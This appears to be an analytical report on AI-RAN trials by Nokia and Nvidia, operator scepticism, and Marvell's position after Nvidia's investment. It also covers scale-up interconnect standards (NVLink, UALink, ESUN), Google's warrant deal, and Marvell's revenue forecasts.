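Nokia's main argument is that its AI software can carry more data on the same spectrum, which operators pay governments billions of dollars to use. It says the gain is already more than 20%, and it is aiming for 50% in 2027 and more than 100% in 2028. At 100%, a channel that now carries 1 gigabit per second would carry 2, and the operator could put off buying spectrum or building masts.

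Nokia also argues that GPU hardware will last longer. IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Nokia’s new AI-RAN platform and Standalone AI-RAN node with Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that a Nokia executive told Light Reading the new products could serve customers deep into the 6G era, unlike Nokia's current Marvell-based equipment. Part of the reason is that radio chip designers have to recover their costs from a market where operators spend about $35 billion a year on all equipment, whereas data centres already pay for the development of GPUs.

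Nvidia published several trial results before the Mobile World Congress trade show in March 2026. More followed in October, when Nvidia listed Deutsche Telekom, Elisa, Orange and BT among the operators making progress with its technology, according to Le Maistre (2026), in *Nvidia boasts greater AI-RAN and AI factory traction with telcos*. IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Orange’s OpenTech 2026 Highlights the AI-RAN Silicon Divide and TCO Reality Check* was published alongside a list of live trials, which the blog's author compiled with help from Google's Gemini. The most informative results are these:

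| Company | Result | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile US | Ran video captioning and other AI alongside 5G, then made a call on its commercial network in October | Nokia software on Nvidia GPUs |
| SoftBank | Sent 16 streams at once with massive MIMO, outdoors | Nvidia GPUs |
| SynaXG, a software company | Reached 36 gigabits per second over 20 carriers while also running AI | One Nvidia server |
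| Elisa, Finland | Completed a field trial in October and plans commercial use in 2027 | Nokia software on Nvidia GPUs |
| Virgin Media O2, UK | Carried 20% more data on the same spectrum | Existing Nokia equipment with Marvell chips |

The first four results are good evidence that GPUs can do the work, including massive MIMO, which many engineers had considered too demanding. They don't show that GPUs do it better or more cheaply than custom chips.

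Virgin Media O2 got about the same improvement from Marvell's existing chips as Nokia has reported for its GPU platform, so the benefit so far seems to come from the AI software. The case for Nvidia's GPUs therefore depends on whether Nokia delivers the larger gains it has promised for 2027 and 2028.

### Why operators and rivals are sceptical

Bruno Zerbib, Orange's chief technology and innovation officer, warned in November 2026 that Orange should avoid a "risky architecture change" that brings no benefit today. He also expected operators to pay for continuing software subscriptions on top of the GPUs.

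Zerbib rejected Nvidia's claim that each dollar spent on GPUs in the network brings an operator $18. He argued that customers would want at least twice the value of what they pay, so each dollar of hardware would have to create $36 of value. He did not think that was realistic on a large scale.

Orange is still interested. *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing* (Blackman, 2026) reported in September that the operator had been preparing to test Nokia's platform in its live network. Orange accepts that AI can improve radio performance but wants to see consistent gains in the live network first, according to *Nokia's 2x spectral efficiency bet meets Orange reality* (de Looper, 2026). Vodafone takes a similar position. Kyriakos Exadaktylos, who is responsible for developing its radio network, likes the algorithms but has not approved GPUs for commercial use.

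These doubts deserve more weight than those of Nvidia's competitors, because Orange and Vodafone would be the buyers. But buyers have a reason to sound reluctant before negotiating a price, and both companies are still spending money on trials.

Demand has been weak elsewhere too. Nvidia said in early 2026 that the Indonesian operator Indosat had moved to "pre-commercial field validation". A few weeks later, IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *AI-RAN Reality Check* (2026) reported that Indosat's work was still confined to a research site in Surabaya. Indosat had no plans to put GPUs at cell sites soon and wanted evidence of their value first.

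Ericsson argues that operators don't need GPUs. It says its own chips already contain thousands of signal-processing cores, which do the same kind of multiplication that AI models rely on. The head of its networks business, Per Narvinger, cites gains of 10% in spectrum efficiency from AI on those chips (Blackman, 2026, *Ready AI-RAN value in custom ASICs, says Ericsson*). TelecomTV's *Ericsson embeds AI in its RAN* reports that 15 operators had tried or deployed Ericsson's AI software by June. SoftBank, one of Nvidia's most enthusiastic partners, publicly praised the software.

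Ericsson's managers also warn that writing software for CUDA could lock Nokia into Nvidia's hardware. Nokia's chief technology officer, Pallavi Mahajan, has replied that a layer in the company's software lets the same code run on Marvell chips, ordinary server CPUs or GPUs. If that works as well as she suggests, Nokia could switch away from Nvidia fairly easily, but operators could also get much of the benefit without buying GPUs. But Ericsson has not ruled out GPUs for its own software. Narvinger said in February that Ericsson would put its software on them if T-Mobile chose them, according to The Mobile Network's *Ericsson driving AI into the RAN, edge and AWS* (2026).

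Power use may be the hardest objection to answer. Mavrakis estimates that the SoftBank server and the Ericsson unit each handle about 20 gigabits per second, but that the server uses 150 watts per gigabit and the Ericsson unit 75. Nvidia and SoftBank claimed that their server used 40% less power per gigabit than custom chips. Mavrakis's figure for the server assumes full load, which could include AI work, so it may be unfair to Nvidia. Even so, a roadside cabinet built for a 1.5-kilowatt unit may not be able to power or cool a 3-kilowatt server.

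The IEEE ComSoc Techblog calls GPUs "an architectural mismatch" for Layer 1, because custom chips do the same fixed calculations on time with far less power. It recommends separate servers for any AI work that operators sell. This argument is sensible for masts with limited power but less convincing for central sites, where one machine can serve many masts and power is easier to supply. Mavrakis, who also preferred custom chips for radio work in 2025, expected GPUs to close the gap as their software improved.

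The cost comparison may already be out of date. Nokia says operators will pay "no hardware premium" for its new platform, and Nvidia now offers a smaller computer, ARC-Compact, that presumably costs less than the server in SoftBank's trial. But Nokia has not published prices, and its promise may not cover the platform's software subscription.

### What it could be worth to Marvell

Phone networks used to matter much more to Marvell. Sales to makers of carrier equipment fell from almost $1.1 billion in fiscal 2023, more than 18% of revenue, to $338 million in fiscal 2025. They recovered to $436 million in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. At that rate, the full year would have been about $580 million, or 7% of Marvell's revenue.

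Even a return to $1.1 billion would add only about $520 million a year, roughly 3% of the revenue Marvell forecast in May for fiscal 2028. Assuming Marvell earned $2,000 from each AI-RAN computer, operators would have to install 260,000 a year to produce that much. At that rate, SoftBank's 6,000 servers would bring in $12 million.

Marvell does not seem to expect a boom in its "communications and other" business, which includes carrier, office-network and consumer chips. The business had revenue of $585 million in the quarter to 2 May, compared with $1.83 billion for data centres. Murphy forecast that it would grow by about 10% in fiscal 2027 and only by low single digits in fiscal 2028, when he expected data centre revenue to grow by about 55%.

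Marvell therefore probably has more to protect than to gain. If Nokia moves all its new equipment to Nvidia's GPUs, Marvell will gradually lose one of its two large base station customers. Marvell might keep some of that business with an Octeon that works with those GPUs.

The market is small for Nvidia too. Operators worldwide spent about $35 billion on radio network equipment in 2024, less than a third of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and chips account for only part of that. AI-RAN is therefore a weak explanation for a $2 billion investment in Marvell, though it may be a good reason to work with the company.

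### What would settle the matter

The most useful test would run the same AI software on a GPU and on a custom chip, with the same radios, and measure the data carried and the electricity used. A laboratory that Vodafone opened in Málaga on 18 November could do much of this. It will compare Nvidia's GPUs with Intel's CPUs and custom telecoms chips.

Nokia's target of 50% for 2027 will be another test. If live networks reach it with GPUs while Marvell-based cards stay near 20%, operators will have a strong reason to pay for GPUs. If both reach it, most operators could upgrade the equipment they have instead.

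It would take a year of figures from a few hundred sites, including hours sold and prices, to show whether operators can find customers for their spare capacity. Trials of radio performance can't show this. SoftBank may be the first to have such figures, since it has built software that finds spare capacity for other companies' AI jobs and plans trials on its commercial network in 2027. For Marvell, the clearest sign would be an order from Nokia or Samsung for a base station that contains both an Octeon and an Nvidia GPU.

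## Whether Marvell can serve both NVLink and its rivals

NVLink Fusion gives hyperscalers more choice only if Marvell remains willing to connect their XPUs to competing networks. If Nvidia's money and technology gradually lead Marvell to favour NVLink, the partnership will look more like a way to keep custom chips dependent on Nvidia. Marvell says it works with everybody, and Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) COMPUTEX 2026 Keynote summary* describes it as a "neutral, strategic enabler". Since Nvidia invested, Marvell has cancelled one product line that competed with NVLink, kept another, and agreed to do much more work for Google.

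### NVLink, UALink and ESUN

UALink is the closest equivalent to NVLink. It lets one XPU read or write another's memory directly, using short messages designed for the purpose. Dave Lazovsky, who came to Marvell with Celestial AI and now runs its data centre networking group, considers UALink inherently more efficient than sending Ethernet packets, according to 张's September 2026 Chinese report, *AI基础设施撞上“墙”！Marvell：铜连接、内存瓶颈成下一阶段算力扩张关键*. A consortium that includes AMD, Google and Microsoft controls the specification, so customers could in principle buy switches from several companies.

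ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking) adapts Ethernet to the same job. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared data centre designs, began work on it in October 2025. ESUN covers how switches forward data without losing any, and leaves chip designers to decide how XPUs request data from each other's memory. Marvell, Broadcom and AMD joined at the start, but so did Nvidia, which sells a lot of Ethernet equipment.

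| | NVLink | UALink | ESUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Nvidia | An industry consortium | The Open Compute Project, building on public Ethernet standards |
| Bandwidth in each direction | 14.4 terabits per second for each XPU with NVLink 6 | 800 gigabits per second for each four-lane port | Depends on the Ethernet ports, which often carry 800 gigabits per second |
| Chips in one network | 72 with NVLink Fusion, and 1,152 on Nvidia's roadmap | Up to 1,024 | No fixed limit |
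| Status in December 2026 | In mass production | Specification published in April 2025, but Marvell has cancelled its native switches | Marvell is developing switches, and ordinary Ethernet switches are in mass production |

The bandwidths of UALink and NVLink 6 differ less than they seem to, because an XPU can have many UALink ports. Eighteen would match NVLink 6 (18 × 800 gigabits per second = 14.4 terabits per second).

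Lazovsky's point about efficiency matters most when XPUs exchange small pieces of data. Ethernet sends data in frames, and each frame takes up about 38 bytes beyond its contents, including the gap before the next one. If an XPU requests data in pieces of 128 bytes, the useful share of the link's capacity is:

- One piece per frame: 128 ÷ (128 + 38) = 77%
- Ten pieces per frame: 1,280 ÷ (1,280 + 38) = 97%

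Packing pieces together recovers most of the lost capacity, but the first piece may have to wait for the other nine. These calculations leave out the addresses that every network has to send in some form. Ethernet has the advantage that many companies make its switches and hyperscalers already know how to run them.

### The cancelled UALink switch

Marvell had planned an unusually large UALink switch. Converge Digest reported that in late 2025 Marvell's chief operating officer, Chris Koopmans, told analysts to expect a 115-terabit-per-second model in the second half of 2026. At 200 gigabits per second per lane, the switch would have about 575 lanes. With 72 of these switches, a customer could have connected 575 XPUs by running one lane from each XPU to each switch. Each XPU would then have had the same bandwidth as with NVLink 6.

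By comparison, each NVLink switch chip in a GB300 rack has 72 connections of 400 gigabits per second, or 28.8 terabits per second, a quarter as much. The larger switch would have suited the systems Lazovsky described in September, when he said customers had no choice but to expand from 144 XPUs to about 576, then further.

Shilov reports that Marvell has abandoned development of native UALink switches, so this switch will not ship as planned. Murphy defended the decision on the December results call with a networking industry saying, "Ethernet always wins". Marvell will instead support UALink over Ethernet, in which XPUs still use UALink's way of requesting memory but send the requests inside Ethernet frames. It will also continue with ESUN.

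Marvell changed course quickly. In May, Murphy listed UALink first among the standards that would replace PCIe switches in scale-up networks. As late as September, Lazovsky said Marvell had put co-packaged optics on both Ethernet and UALink switches.

Nvidia had an obvious interest in the outcome because UALink was the standard most like its own, but there is no public evidence that it asked Marvell to cancel anything. According to Shilov's headline, other companies have dropped UALink too, which suggests weak demand. Marvell also kept its Ethernet products, so any attempt by Nvidia to stop it from competing with NVLink had little success. Those products are probably a bigger threat to NVLink than UALink was, because Ethernet has more suppliers.

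A more ordinary explanation is that Marvell has very few potential customers for these switches. Lazovsky said roughly four companies account for more than 75% of the market for data centre infrastructure. He said the large buyers were taking three approaches to scale-up networks: Ethernet, UALink, and a proprietary network that one company was building for itself. If only one or two buyers wanted native UALink, one buyer's change of plan could have left Marvell with too few orders to justify the product.

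Marvell may not have given up much by switching to Ethernet. It already has a 100-terabit Ethernet platform, which could provide about 500 lanes at 200 gigabits each, compared with 575 on the cancelled switch. UALink's electrical signalling is based on Ethernet's, so Marvell should be able to reuse some of the engineering.

Customers may find the change harder. An XPU with a native UALink port can't use an Ethernet switch without translation, so a hyperscaler that had started designing such an XPU would have to change the port or find another switch supplier. Whatever Marvell's motive, that hyperscaler now has one fewer alternative to NVLink.

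### Why Marvell has a reason to keep selling Ethernet

Marvell can earn money from the XPU whichever network a customer chooses, but it can sell the switches only if the customer chooses Ethernet, because Nvidia supplies the switches in an NVLink system. Murphy said in May that several large customers were working with Marvell on scale-up switches and that each project could bring in several billion dollars over its lifetime, according to Benzinga's transcript.

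Suppose a hyperscaler builds a million XPUs, each with 72 lanes, and connects them with Marvell's 100-terabit Ethernet switches at an assumed price of $5,000 per switch chip:

- Lanes: 1,000,000 × 72 = 72 million
- Switch chips: 72 million ÷ 500 = 144,000
- Revenue: 144,000 × $5,000 = $720 million

If the hyperscaler used NVLink instead, Marvell would lose that revenue, though it might sell some retimers or optical parts. The price is a guess, and larger networks with two layers would need more switches. But the estimate shows why Marvell would not want every customer to choose NVLink, even with Nvidia as a shareholder. That commercial interest protects customers better than a promise to stay neutral.

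Marvell still has a good reason to offer NVLink, because some customers might otherwise take the whole XPU to MediaTek or Alchip. Losing the XPU would usually cost Marvell much more than losing the switches. Marvell will therefore probably sell any network that enough customers ask for.

### What a hyperscaler might fear

A hyperscaler has to share a lot of information with its design house. According to 张, Lazovsky said Marvell embeds itself in customers' development teams and helps plan their next switches several years ahead. Will Chu, who runs Marvell's custom cloud business, said customers build their own protocols and optimisations into the XPU because it is so closely connected to its scale-up network.

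Nvidia could use what Marvell's engineers learn from this work. For example, if Nvidia knew that a hyperscaler's next XPU was due in mid-2028 with 50% more memory, it could offer a discount on GPUs just before the hyperscaler placed its XPU orders. Nvidia might also learn which weaknesses in its own products had led customers to build XPUs.

Nvidia's stake is small and carries no vote for directors, so it gives Nvidia no right to any of this. Marvell never has to repay the $2 billion, so the most Nvidia could do as a shareholder is sell its shares.

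Confidentiality agreements should provide further protection. Design houses normally sign them with each customer, and can assign separate teams to competing customers. Marvell has not published its agreements or said whether it separates the engineers who work with Nvidia from those who design XPUs. Still, the industry has long relied on such arrangements. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and many of its competitors, and would lose much of its business if customers stopped trusting it with their designs.

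Nvidia's stake gives it little financial reason to want Marvell's customers to succeed. Its share of every $100 million in Marvell profit is $2.4 million. If problems with an XPU led a hyperscaler to buy an extra $1 billion of GPUs, Nvidia would gain far more from the GPUs than it lost on its Marvell stake. Hyperscalers therefore have to rely on Marvell's own interest in making their XPUs succeed, since its other shareholders own more than 97% of the company and would lose heavily if a large customer left.

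Nvidia probably has more influence as a customer than as a shareholder. It had this influence before it bought any shares, because it could move some of its orders for optical chips elsewhere if it disliked what Marvell was doing for its competitors. Marvell has not said how much Nvidia buys, so outsiders can't judge how serious such a threat would be.

Using NVLink creates a separate risk of revealing a hyperscaler's plans to Nvidia. Each XPU needs at least one NVLink chiplet, so a hyperscaler that ordered 300,000 chiplets for early 2028 would reveal roughly how many XPUs it planned to build and when. Nvidia might also need to know about the XPU's package, power and cooling to help with the rack. The risk would also exist if MediaTek or Alchip were the design house, while a Marvell customer could avoid it by choosing Ethernet. Hyperscalers that want to keep their plans from Nvidia therefore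 have more reason to avoid NVLink than to avoid Marvell.

### Google's agreement with Marvell

No hyperscaler appears to have said publicly what it thinks of Nvidia's stake in Marvell. The best available evidence of a hyperscaler's view is Google's agreement to expand its work with Marvell. Google signed it four months after Nvidia invested, so it must have known about the investment.

The agreement covers chips that work with Google's TPUs, including AI inference accelerators, storage controllers, network interface controllers and memory products. The network interface controllers could be the TPU networking chip that press reports linked to Marvell in June, but Marvell has not said so. These controllers usually connect a machine to the scale-out network, so they would not compete directly with NVLink. The inference accelerators compete more clearly with Nvidia's products.

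Marvell also gave Google a warrant to buy up to 58,970,907 of its shares at $206.58 each. BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026) reports the total price as about $12.18 billion. A small portion of the warrant becomes usable, or vests, over the first year. The rest vests in 240 equal steps, one for every $500 million Google spends on custom products by the end of fiscal 2033, under the terms Marvell disclosed. Google could become a larger shareholder than Nvidia:

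- Shares that vest during the first year: 1,360,867
- Shares for each $500 million of purchases: 57,610,040 ÷ 240 = about 240,042
- Steps needed to pass Nvidia's 21,778,000 as-converted shares: (21,778,000 − 1,360,867) ÷ 240,042 = 85.1, so 86 steps, or $43 billion of purchases

Google may never spend the $120 billion, or nearly $18 billion a year, needed to earn every share. Futurum considers that total more of an aspiration than a forecast. Marvell disclosed no minimum purchase or exclusivity, and Google can move any of the projects to another design house. Broadcom remains under contract to design and supply the TPUs themselves through 2031.

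The warrant works as a discount that grows with Marvell's share price. Futurum calculates that it was worth about 1.1% of Google's purchases when the shares were at $230, and would have been worth 5.9% at their June high of $329.88. On 2 December the shares traded at $143.90, so Google had no reason to exercise the warrant at $206.58. It has until August 2033 to do so, but for now the possible discount gives it little reason to favour Marvell.

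Google's agreement is still good evidence that Nvidia's stake did not make Marvell unacceptable to one of Nvidia's strongest competitors. It is weaker evidence that other hyperscalers also find Marvell acceptable, because Google already had Broadcom and MediaTek working on TPUs and so took less risk than a company that relied on Marvell for its main accelerator.

Amazon and Microsoft might now worry about Google as well as Nvidia. Google could eventually own about 7% of Marvell, which Futurum says also has programmes with Amazon and Microsoft. Unlike Nvidia's preferred stock, common shares bought with Google's warrant would normally carry a vote for directors. Google's potential stake makes Marvell more neutral in one sense, because no single competitor's interest dominates, but Marvell also has to reassure more of its customers about confidentiality.

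### NVLink Fusion in Marvell's forecasts

If hyperscalers were adopting NVLink Fusion quickly, Marvell would have good reason to tell investors. It raised its revenue forecast for fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028, four times after the Nvidia deal:

| Date in 2026 | Forecast for fiscal 2028 | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, before the deal | About $15 billion | Data centre growth of almost 50% |
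| 27 May | About $16.5 billion | Interconnect, custom chips and Ethernet switches |
| 27 August | About $18 billion | Growth in all the main data centre businesses |
| 6 October | About $20 billion | Data centre demand, especially for custom chips |
| 1 December | More than $22 billion | Very strong AI orders from large cloud companies |

The forecast rose by almost half in nine months, but Marvell does not appear to have attributed any of the increase to NVLink Fusion. Murphy came closest on a call in May, when he said the partnership should create new opportunities for both companies. Later in the call, he gave three reasons why custom revenue would more than double in fiscal 2028: growth in existing projects, more than ten XPU attach products, and a new XPU for a large customer. The new XPU would provide about a third of the growth. He did not connect any of the three to NVLink.

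In August, Murphy said he expected data centre revenue to grow by more than 60% in fiscal 2028, with every major part of that business contributing, according to Webull's transcript. Futurum's *Marvell Q2 FY 2027* (2026) reports that the custom business was expected to have its larger effect in fiscal 2029 and later.

Marvell has given figures for other new businesses but not for NVLink Fusion. On the March call it expected two acquisitions, Celestial AI and XConn, to contribute about $250 million in fiscal 2028, according to *Marvell Technology, Inc. Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call*. In May it forecast sales of switches, optical modules for links between data centres, and scale-up optics. The missing figure suggests that Marvell expected little revenue from NVLink Fusion soon, or couldn't separate that revenue from the rest.

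The fiscal 2028 forecast is a poor test of the March deal because an XPU begun after the announcement would probably not reach production until after that fiscal year. Murphy said in May that Marvell's custom forecasts rested on designs it had already won, going back to the summer of 2025. Marvell could meet even its fiscal 2029 target of more than $10 billion in custom revenue without newer designs. It had been offering NVLink Fusion for only about a month when that summer began, so few of those designs probably started with an NVLink port.

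杨 reports in *Marvell大涨！上调2028年营收预期至200亿美元，数据中心需求强劲* that Marvell used its October investor day to forecast revenue of $70 billion to $90 billion in fiscal 2031, with about $30 billion from custom chips and $37.5 billion from interconnect. Analysts had expected total revenue of about $47 billion. An XPU begun because of the March deal could have been on sale for more than two years by fiscal 2031, but 杨 reports no separate figure for NVLink Fusion.

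Even Marvell would find such a figure hard to calculate. Suppose a tenth of its custom revenue in fiscal 2031, or $3 billion, comes from XPUs with NVLink ports. If Marvell would have won half of that work anyway, using a different network, the partnership would be responsible for only $1.5 billion, or less than 2% of total revenue at the middle of the forecast range. NVLink Fusion could therefore succeed well enough to matter to several customers without noticeably changing Marvell's results.

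Marvell's quarterly results since the deal have the same limitation. Revenue growth was 28% in the quarter to 2 May, 37% in the next and 52% in the third. Data centre revenue rose from $1.83 billion to $2.65 billion over those three quarters, and Marvell expected the figure for the quarter to January 2027 to be more than double that of a year earlier. Shipments of optical products, switches and custom chips designed before the deal can explain this growth.

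The phone-network part of the partnership has had no visible effect on sales either. Revenue from communications and other markets fell to $505 million in the quarter to 31 October, 9% less than a year earlier, according to 金融界. In August, Murphy still expected this business to grow by close to 10% for the full year. Reaching 10% would now take about $650 million in revenue in the final quarter.

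### What could show whether customers use it

A named customer for a Marvell-designed XPU with an NVLink port would be the first clear sign of demand. But plans can change before a chip ships, so the announcement alone would not prove much. A year after Amazon said Trainium4 would connect to NVLink, outsiders still couldn't tell which network its largest systems would use.

An XPU in use with NVLink would be much stronger evidence. Outside researchers could verify this by looking for the chiplet in the package or Nvidia's switch trays in the rack. The earliest designs could be ready in 2027, so the absence of one would start to count as evidence by the end of that year. For projects prompted by the March 2026 deal, late 2028 would be a fairer time to judge.

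Marvell could release an NVLink retimer or optical part sooner, because neither depends on a new XPU. The release would show what Marvell meant by "NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking", but not that XPU owners had chosen NVLink, because Nvidia might use the part in its own GPU racks.

Marvell's Ethernet business will be a better guide to whether the company stays neutral. If a hyperscaler installs large numbers of Marvell's ESUN switches, Marvell will have shown that it can sell a competing network while Nvidia owns its shares. If Marvell cancels those switches too while other companies keep selling theirs, customers will have good reason to suspect Nvidia's influence. Google's purchases should also become easier to track, because each part of the warrant that vests will represent another $500 million spent on chips for a competing AI platform.

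The most informative case would be a hyperscaler that used NVLink in one XPU and then asked Marvell to connect its next XPU to Ethernet. The hyperscaler's costs and delays would show how hard it is to leave NVLink, which neither Marvell nor Nvidia has been willing to estimate.
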